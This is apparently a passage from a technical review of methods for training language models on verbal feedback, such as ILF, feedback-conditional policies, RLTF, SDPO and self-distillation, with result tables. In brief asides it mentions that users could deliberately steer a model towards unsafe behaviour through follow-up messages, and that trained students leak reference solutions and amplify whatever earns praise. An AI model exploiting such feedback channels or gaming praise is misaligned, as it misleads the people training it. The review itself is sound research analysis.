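ILF's lead over training on human summaries is only about one standard error. The large gain comes from adding the comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on them, had the ILF model write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one with the highest score. This beat both ILF alone and using the reward model to pick from 64 summaries by the original GPT-3. Comments and comparisons therefore seem to provide different information. But picking from 64 GPT-3 summaries also beat taking a single ILF summary, so the experiment doesn't show that comments are the better form of feedback.

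Scheurer and colleagues also measured how much of each comment reached the rewrite.

| Summary | Fixes the flaw that the comment named | Better than the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without the comment | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Rewrite with the comment | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Best of five rewrites with the comment | 57.4% | 69.1% |

Before training began, even the best of five rewrites left out the comment's main point more than two-fifths of the time. Nearly a third of the rewrites made without any comment fixed the flaw, just because the model had a second try.

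The model has to be good enough to use a critique. When asked to remove a few named offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. Small models have improved since then. In 2026, Song and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 38% of the competition problems in MATH500 at the first attempt and 58% after reading a critique. But on a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a grid, its score stayed at 3.4% after the critique.

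A later paper, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, extended ILF to programming, where tests can check the result. Without such a check, a rewrite can follow a comment and still be wrong. If someone comments that the backup used in the database repair dates from after the fault, the model still has nine others to choose from. It may pick another bad one, and the agent will then train on that rewrite if it appears to follow the comment.

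### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

The second approach trains the model on text that pairs each answer with the comment it received. The model learns to produce the answer given the comment, so no rewrite is needed. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns to link them with negative comments.

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) trains a model on texts that each contain a worse and a better answer to the same question, labelled with words such as "Bad" and "Good". When the trained model is used, the prompt includes "Good". Judges preferred its summaries to those from RLHF in 45% of comparisons and preferred the RLHF summaries in 31%. Replacing the labels with fuller phrases helped only a little, with the fuller version winning 15% of comparisons, losing 11% and tying the rest. Liu and colleagues generated the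 phrases from ratings with fixed templates, so the phrases could add little information beyond the ratings.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALT, which labels training text with one of five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and then prompts the model for "nontoxic" text. ALT's toxicity score was 0.082, against 0.148 for a similar method that used arbitrary tokens instead of phrases. It probably helped that the model had already learned what "toxic" meant. The paper also reports 62% less toxicity than PPO, but PPO's score came from earlier work that used an older version of the toxicity classifier. Rescoring the arbitrary-token method with the current version lowered its score by a quarter, so the advantage over PPO is probably smaller than 62%.

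On summaries, ALT matched PPO using 19,000 training prompts to PPO's 116,000 when it conditioned the model on fixed feedback phrases. It failed when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments instead, with GPT-4 preferring the trained model's summaries to the starting model's only 51% of the time.

### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, got the idea to work with free-form comments. Their *feedback-conditional policy* tries to match the answers that would have received a given comment. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a comment $c$, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities it should have:

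$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the chance that the reviewer writes $c$ about answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose the database agent picks the right backup in 10% of attempts. The reviewer writes "correct and clear" about roughly 80% of the right repairs and 5% of the wrong ones, the latter through carelessness. Of the repairs with that comment, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, are right. If the prompt asks for a repair that would earn "correct and clear", a policy that fits the formula exactly will pick the right backup 64% of the time.

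Nobody has to calculate these probabilities. The starting model writes answers, the reviewer comments on them, and supervised fine-tuning then minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}},\; c \sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

In practice the comment goes in front of the prompt, between two special markers.

A second, online stage repeats the process. The policy answers new prompts that ask for praise, the reviewer comments on those answers, and the policy trains on the new pairs. Each round multiplies the odds of a right repair by 16, the ratio of 80% to 5%, so a second round in the example would raise the share of right repairs from 64% to 97%.

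Anything else that attracts praise gets multiplied in the same way. Many comments in the experiment praised concise answers, and during training the answers grew shorter and the loss became unstable. When Luo and colleagues removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

For their main experiments, Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on and scored each answer. The policy trained on the comments, and GRPO used the scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

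| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The policy trained on comments was about as accurate as the best of the others, so the extra information in the comments added little accuracy. The comments did give users more control. On MATH500, the first-stage policy scored 68.5% when the prompt asked for an answer that would earn praise, and 17.1% when it asked for one that would earn a comment such as "incoherent and incomplete". When the requested comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the answers contained code. Rough comments in the style of ordinary users also worked, leading to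 32.8% in mathematics in a smaller set-up, against 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

The description "without scalar rewards" is slightly too strong, because Luo and colleagues used correctness checks to choose one right and one wrong answer to each question for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to find comments positive enough to ask for. They also prove that, for any one comment $c^+$, the ideal policy maximises $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ minus the KL divergence from the starting model. This is the penalised reward from RLHF with $\beta = 1$, so once a user has chosen the praise to ask for, the goal is again a single number. With verbal feedback, the user can choose among many such goals after training, without having to calculate any of the numbers.

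Song and colleagues raise the more serious objection that such policies use feedback "as a goal in hindsight" and not as a step towards a better answer. If the comment is that step 3 used a backup from after the fault, the policy learns to make that mistake when prompted with that comment. In use, the policy is prompted with "correct and clear", which doesn't mention backups, so the criticism can help only indirectly, through weights that the good and bad cases share.

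Luo and colleagues hope that the model will combine comments, as an image generator can draw a surfing banana without having been trained on a picture of one. A model trained on the comments "correct but redundant" and "compact but full of typos" might produce an answer that is correct and compact. This is plausible, but their tests don't measure it, only how well the policy follows the kinds of comments it was trained on.

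### Learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from text feedback* (RLTF), does use the critique as a step towards a better answer. The agent answers a prompt $x_0$ with $y_0$, a critic comments on it, and the agent writes a second answer, $y_1$. In use there will be no critic, so the aim is to raise the reward of the first answer:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0, y)\big]$$

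Rewarding both attempts doesn't reliably achieve this, because the agent can get better at following critiques without needing them any less. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the agent has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. After GRPO on both attempts, the agent got 63.6% of its second answers right but only 35.2% of its first. Ordinary GRPO, with one attempt and no critic, got 37.3% right.

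The first of two remedies, RLTF-SD (for "self-distillation"), treats the second answer as if the agent had written it first. For $N$ pairs of attempts at the same prompt, the extra update is:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0), \qquad A_i = R(x_0, y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j R(x_0, y_0^j)$$

The baseline is the average reward of the first attempts. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the answers it is training on, here the second attempts. Suppose 2 of 8 first attempts succeed and, after critiques, all 8 second attempts succeed. With the usual baseline, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent learns nothing from the eight corrections. With the first-attempt baseline, every advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The usual baseline loses more of the training signal as the critiques improve. If 95% of second attempts succeed, about two-thirds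 of groups of eight contain no failures and so give no update.

ILF, by comparison, gives every chosen rewrite the same weight and learns nothing from bad ones. Song and colleagues found that a version of ILF that imitates only correct second answers did worse than RLTF-SD.

RLTF-SD omits a correction for bias. The agent wrote $y_1$ after reading the critique, so an unbiased update would multiply each term by the probability of $y_1$ without the critique divided by its probability with it. Over a long answer, this ratio becomes extreme. On problems from AIME 2024, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about $10^{62}$. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave more accurate results without the correction than with clipped versions of it.

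### Predicting the critique

The other remedy, RLTF-FM (for "feedback modelling"), trains the agent to write the critic's comment as well as to solve the problem. It maximises:

$$J_{\text{both}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h -\log \pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big]$$

$J_{\text{both}}$ is the expected total reward of the two attempts, $c_h$ is the critique of attempt $h$, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, is the weight of the prediction task. The agent predicts the critique in response to a separate prompt, so it doesn't start criticising itself in the middle of a solution.

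The likely reason that predicting critiques improves the solutions is that an agent can't predict "you assumed Avery is truthful without proof" unless something in its weights detects the unproved assumption, and it uses the same weights to write its next solution. Prediction also lets the agent learn from every token of the critique, even when every attempt in a group has failed. Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of early training, that training on reward alone can leave the weights almost unchanged in some useful directions, and that predicting critiques moves them in those directions. They don't prove that this movement raises the reward.

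Two other experiments suggest that prediction depends heavily on the quality of the critiques. Luo and colleagues trained a model only to imitate GPT-5-nano's short comments, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with high-quality critiques, in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.0% to 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for imitating rewrites. RLTF-FM is less vulnerable to poor critiques because the reward still trains the solutions.

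### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The table shows the share of first answers that were correct after training, with no critic present. DAPO and DeepMath are the two sets of training problems.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, both attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
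| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, after DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, after DeepMath | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

On two of the puzzles, both methods more than double GRPO's score. On Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero, rewarding both attempts was enough by itself. In mathematics, the gains over the better GRPO score are 2 to 6 points on MATH500 and at most 3 points on AIME, which has only 30 questions. Song and colleagues point out that the test puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles, while the mathematics tests match their training sets less closely. A critique of one Knights and Knaves puzzle applies almost word for word to the next.

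When a language model scored short stories from 1 to 10, RLTF-SD reached 8.8 and RLTF-FM 8.4, compared with 6.8 for GRPO.

Song and colleagues tested whether the detail in critiques mattered by replacing each critique with one sentence giving only the verdict, correct or incorrect. RLTF-SD then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. The agent still had a second attempt and knew the verdict, so the added benefit of the full critiques must have come from the rest of their content.

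That benefit may be partly ordinary teaching by a stronger model. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques for a Llama model with 8 billion. It was told to give hints, but some of its critiques contained the solution. One comment on a failed Shortest Path attempt lists every square on a working route, and another corrects a wrong sum by giving the right total. These are closer to corrective examples than to critiques. Song and colleagues did not compare their methods with distilling the larger model directly, so the results don't show how well an agent would learn from a critic no stronger than itself, or from a person who can see that an answer is wrong but can't solve the problem.

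An agent trained with RLTF-FM can predict critiques, so it can criticise its own answers when no critic is available. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, revising answers this way helped these agents more than it helped agents trained on reward alone, though the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

### Pooling critiques across a group

When attempts at a problem fail in different ways, each critique covers only one of the failures. GOLF, Huang and colleagues' method, puts all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for new answers. If every original attempt failed and a new answer succeeds, GOLF replaces one of the failures with that answer. In a group of eight, the new answer then has an advantage of 0.875 and each remaining failure has −0.125, whereas with GRPO alone the model would learn nothing from the group. The model also gets rewards for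 the new answers themselves, so it improves at using critiques as well as at solving problems.

On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 58.5% with GOLF, 55.5% with a method that uses critiques of single attempts, and 55.1% with GRPO. For mathematics, the critic could see the correct answers. On programming problems, GOLF solved 47.7%, about 3.6 points more than GRPO and level with SDPO, in which the model acts as its own teacher when given feedback.

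A Llama model averaged 50.2 on open-ended tests such as chat and creative writing when trained with GOLF, compared with 40.9 when trained with single critiques, but almost half of that lead comes from one of the six measures. For the Qwen3 model, GOLF led the best alternative by about 2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF learns 2.2 times as fast as training on rewards alone, but they measure speed in training steps, and each GOLF step includes a second group of answers.

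They then removed each source of information in turn. On open-ended tasks, performance fell by 18.9% without the critiques and by 12.2% without the other attempts. In mathematics, it fell by 4.9% without the critiques and by 6.6% without the other attempts, so the model's own failures were at least as useful there as comments from a critic that knew the answer. Adding a rewrite to every group, including those that already had successes, worked much worse than adding one only where it was needed.

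### When one comment changes too much

People rarely say where a comment applies. For example, "The backup must be older than the fault" holds for every repair of corrupted data, but not for a routine test of the newest backup. A model trained on the comment has to infer its scope, and often applies it too broadly.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 comments that each apply only in some situations. One comment asks for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions. It shouldn't affect the answer to a question about the Haitian revolution or, in a harder case, one about C++ libraries.

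Their remedy, C3PO, starts with GPT-4 reading the comment and writing three things: the kinds of request it might affect, prompts to which it applies, and similar-looking prompts to which it doesn't. A fixed collection supplies unrelated prompts. The model answers the relevant prompts, then revises its answers to follow the comment, which gives pairs for DPO. For all the other prompts, its original answers become targets for supervised fine-tuning:

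$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{relevant}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}^{\text{unrelated}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}^{\text{similar}}$$

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A score of 1 in the first column would mean the model follows the comment much better than before wherever it applies, and a score of 0 in the second would mean no change anywhere else.

| Method | Follows the comment where it applies | Changes elsewhere |
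|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the relevant pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Leaving the comment in the prompt had the strongest effect where the comment applied, but it also changed behaviour a great deal elsewhere, despite an instruction to use the comment only when relevant. DPO without the other prompts changed behaviour more where the comment did not apply than where it did. C3PO kept most of the wanted effect and removed most of the unwanted one. A stricter version that held the model to its full original probabilities on the other prompts made it follow the comment much less.

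Stephan and colleagues also combined comments by training a separate low-rank add-on for each one and then adding two of the add-ons together. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both comments about as well as it had followed each alone. They didn't test larger combinations, in which conflicts would be more likely.

C3PO turns a one-sentence comment into a training set with 960 similar-looking and 960 unrelated prompts, so most of what the model learns about the comment's scope comes from GPT-4 rather than the person who wrote it. If GPT-4 interprets that scope too narrowly, training will preserve some of the behaviour the person wanted to change.

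## Using the model with feedback as its own teacher

In RLTF, the agent has to write a second answer before it can learn from a critique. It takes less compute to keep the first answer and measure how the critique changes the probability of each token in it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method called *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO).

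### How SDPO works

SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The model, acting as the student, writes a group of answers to a question.
2. The environment responds to each answer in words. For a program, the response might be "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the crash.
3. The same model, now acting as the teacher, reads the question and the feedback. It writes nothing new, but computes how probable each token of the old answer is now.
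4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Step 3 is quick because the teacher scores the whole answer in one pass.

In one example, the task is to write a short Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Although the feedback doesn't mention any code, adding it to the prompt lowers the model's probabilities for the tokens that extend the range to n and hardly changes its probabilities for the rest of the function.

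For an answer $y$ to a question $x$ with feedback $c$, the loss is:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer before position $t$, and the bar means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to a policy gradient with a separate advantage for every possible next token $v$:

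$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The table compares the two methods for the failed database repair, after the comment "that backup dates from after the fault". The probabilities are invented, and each option counts as one token.

| Option | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
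|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service (step 1, chosen) | 95% | 96% | +0.01 | −0.25 |
| Newest backup (step 3, chosen) | 60% | 3% | −3.0 | −0.25 |
| 2 March backup (step 3, not chosen) | 10% | 25% | +0.9 | None |

The last row shows the main difference from Text2Grad, whose token rewards can mark the newest backup as wrong but can't indicate which one to use instead. SDPO also adjusts the probabilities of options that the student didn't choose. If the comment were "use the backup from 2 March", the teacher would put nearly all of its probability on that backup, and the student would learn to choose it.

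The teacher shares its weights with the student, so it changes during training. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest weights for the teacher, training eventually broke down, and the best score on a programming test was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start gave 48.8%, and two slowly changing teachers gave 49.3% and 50.6%. Replacing the reverse KL in the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence also made training more stable.

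### Results against GRPO

The main test trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Feedback during training came from a random half of each problem's unit tests, and the final score came from the full set. Because the model was trained and tested on the same problems, the results don't show how well it would do on new ones.

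SDPO differs from GRPO in that it uses feedback in words and gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, which left one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO. So the feedback helped even when reduced to one number per answer, and helped more when each token kept its own advantage.

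They also varied what the teacher saw. These scores are from a shorter run.

| Teacher's extra information | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct answer by the student, if the group had one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the answer under review | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO did no better than GRPO's final score, so much of its advantage depends on combining them with a correct answer. Showing the teacher the faulty answer made it more likely to repeat the mistake.

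When there is no written feedback, SDPO can use a correct answer from the group as feedback on the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on science questions and on choosing the right software tool. The table gives the best score reached within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3, GRPO | Qwen3, SDPO | Olmo3, GRPO | Olmo3, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
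| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO averaged 70.2% overall and GRPO 66.6%. About two-thirds of that lead comes from chemistry with the Olmo3 model. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3.

SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as more efficient reasoning.

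The method needs a model that can interpret feedback. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Problems the model almost never solves

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a problem before any attempt succeeds, because it learns from the error messages that failed attempts produce. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine hard problems, each of which the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. For each problem, they trained a separate copy of the model while it attempted a solution.

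SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. It needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. It also solved one problem that neither alternative solved, after 321 attempts.

At the start, the teacher almost never solved these problems either, even with feedback on one attempt. But it could identify some of the errors, and many small corrections eventually added up to a solution. However, this evidence comes from only nine problems, and Hübotter and colleagues left out any that no method solved.

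### A hint at the faulty turn

A coding agent may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one rollout, and one bad tool call among hundreds of good ones will hardly change the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a version of self-distillation that targets such mistakes.

Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and gets the error "Tool not found". Cursor inserts a hint just before that turn, such as a reminder listing the available tools. The hint makes the model give a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Training then moves the student, which is the same model without the hint, towards these probabilities for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole rollout continues at the same time. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and for how the model communicates.

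Cursor says Composer 2.5 is a substantial improvement on Composer 2, but the company also trained it on harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic ones. Cursor published no ablation (a comparison with the same training minus the hints), so outsiders can't tell how much the hints contributed.

In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. They first showed that, before this training, the model made fewer mistakes when given reminders at the right moments, although the reminders mostly pointed to information it already had. In training, the teacher is given two kinds of reminder about each failed rollout. The first is based on the final test results and stays in view throughout, while reminders of the second kind each apply to a single turn. The student learns to repeat successful rollouts without a teacher.

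The trained model's success rate across three software benchmarks was 11.3 percentage points higher than the original's. On a set of 200 tasks, its mistakes fell from 446 to 222. The training also included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, one on 8,000 successful rollouts and one on 2,000 examples of following reminders, so these gains don't measure the effect of self-distillation alone.

### Learning from a user's next message

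People who use a chatbot rarely press a feedback button, but they often reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these replies as the feedback in SDPO. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." With this complaint in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the words after "YES", and training makes the student less likely to add them.

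The method needs no labels, and nobody has to decide whether a reply is positive or negative. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the advantages are close to zero, so the student learns almost nothing from the exchange.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, containing about 50,000 replies. WildFeedback is roughly 3% of a larger collection, WildChat, and is weighted towards conversations in which users complain or ask for changes. The researchers also trained on an equally large random sample of WildChat. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

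| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard technical requests (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and most of them disappear with random conversations. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model gained more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard technical ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the models being trained were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers halved the smaller model's score on general requests, to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' replies.

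The method adapted to individual users much faster. One simulated user wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the summaries, so real users may be harder to satisfy.

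Follow-up messages, like other comments, don't specify how broadly a correction should apply. When a user asks for a more formal draft of an email, training penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in later emails too, whether or not the user wanted that. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could deliberately use follow-up messages to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Solutions that leak

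Self-distillation is easiest to set up when a dataset already contains worked solutions, because the teacher can read them. This variant is called *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), and it has drawn most of the criticism.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that student models trained this way started to refer to solutions that weren't in their prompts. One wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". Such leaks became more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

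Their explanation is that the student can never fully match a teacher that knows more. They split the loss into two parts:

$$L_{\text{OPSD}} = L^{*} + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

The student can reduce the first part, $L^{*}$, but not the second, which is the information that the solution $R$ gives about the next token $Y_t$ beyond the question $X$ and the text so far. Suppose half the solutions to a type of problem start with algebra and half with geometry. The teacher has read the solution, so it is certain which comes first. The student hasn't, so the best it can do is give each a probability of 50%, which leaves a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at that token. Averaged over all solutions, the remaining updates towards algebra and geometry cancel out. But training uses one solution at a time, and Yang and colleagues argue that the student eventually starts to memorise which solution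 goes with which question.

The same argument applies to any feedback the student couldn't have worked out for itself, such as a bare instruction to use the 2 March backup. It is safer to give the rule that the backup must be older than the fault, because the student can find the date of the fault in the logs.

### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A model can also become more accurate while losing some of the methods it knew. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field up to August 2026, Robert and Qader (2026) call this *collapse* and cite measurements on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Self-distillation raised the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

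One cause is that the teacher usually receives the student's most common solution. If nine in ten of the student's correct answers use substitution and one uses elimination, a correct answer picked at random will usually use substitution. The teacher then gives elimination a low probability, and the student uses it even less. This applies to SDPO whenever the feedback is another answer from the group.

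Another cause is that a teacher given the solution has little uncertainty to express. It assigns a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model reconsiders its approach, and the student stops writing them. Robert and Qader cite a test in which this reduced the accuracy of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. SDPO's short answers could therefore be a sign of this problem as well as a gain in efficiency. The repeated "Wait" in Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry example clearly wasn't helping, but a harder problem may need some reconsideration.

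Robert and Qader rank the information a teacher can see by how much of the solution it gives away. They rank the final answer as the riskiest, followed by a worked solution, and plans, lists of criteria and error messages as safer. They say the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

### An audit of what reaches the student

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) traces worked solutions through each stage of self-distillation in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

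The first experiment tested whether the teacher could use a solution. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, the teacher's success rate was 1.1% without the solution, 64.2% with it, and 1.7% with a solution to a different problem. When continuing from a student's mistake, the teacher reached a correct answer in 88.5% of attempts, up from 66%.

But the teachers were bad at recognising the student's mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal showed three teachers partial answers and asked whether each was correct so far. When the teachers could see the solution, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the wrong partial answers. The two larger teachers flagged more when they couldn't see it. Apparently, a teacher can use the solution to solve the problem again without working out where the student went wrong.

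The teachers' probabilities had the same weakness. Showing the teachers the solution changed their probabilities, but they did not consistently disagree more with wrong answers than with right ones.

Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with teachers given the solution and with teachers given only the problem. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The largest lasting gains came when the teacher had this mode on and the student had it off. On five mathematics contests, students in that set-up scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points higher, from the smallest model to the largest, when their teachers did not have the solution. The 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. When the teacher had the solution and all stages used the same mode, the gains did not last.

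They call this pattern *reasoning arbitrage*. In finance, arbitrage means profiting from a difference in the price of the same thing between two markets. Here the same model is better at mathematics in one mode than in the other, and training transfers some of that ability to the weaker mode. An experimenter who compared the student only with its starting point would see a large gain and could wrongly attribute it to the solution.

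In a last, small test, student models trained on verified corrections of wrong answers got better at predicting the corrections but no better at recovering from errors when they wrote answers themselves.

The audit gave teachers worked solutions rather than critiques or error messages, so it applies only partly to SDPO. It is most relevant to the version of SDPO that shows the teacher a correct answer from the group. An error message describes what the student's own program did, and a critique may identify exactly where an answer went wrong, which these teachers failed to do.

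### Showing the teacher a critique

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They argue that finding an error takes reasoning, because it means comparing the answer with the solution step by step, and a teacher that only scores existing tokens never makes that comparison. If a model first writes a critique, it searches for the error as it writes, and the teacher can then use the result.

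They located the errors in wrong answers and measured how much the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first one. The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in standard deviations from the changes at correct passages in the same answer. If the teacher is useful, the first number should be positive, meaning its probabilities change more at the error, and the second should be negative, meaning it gives a lower probability to what the student wrote.

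| What the teacher saw | Logic puzzles | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same solution the first teacher saw, so the difference comes from the form of the information. The small model's own critiques had much less effect, probably because they found a real error in only about a fifth of the wrong answers, compared with about three-fifths for GPT-5.2. A 32-billion-parameter model did better with its own critiques, but still worse than with GPT-5.2's. For now, good critiques usually have to come from a stronger model, which reduces the appeal of a model that teaches itself.

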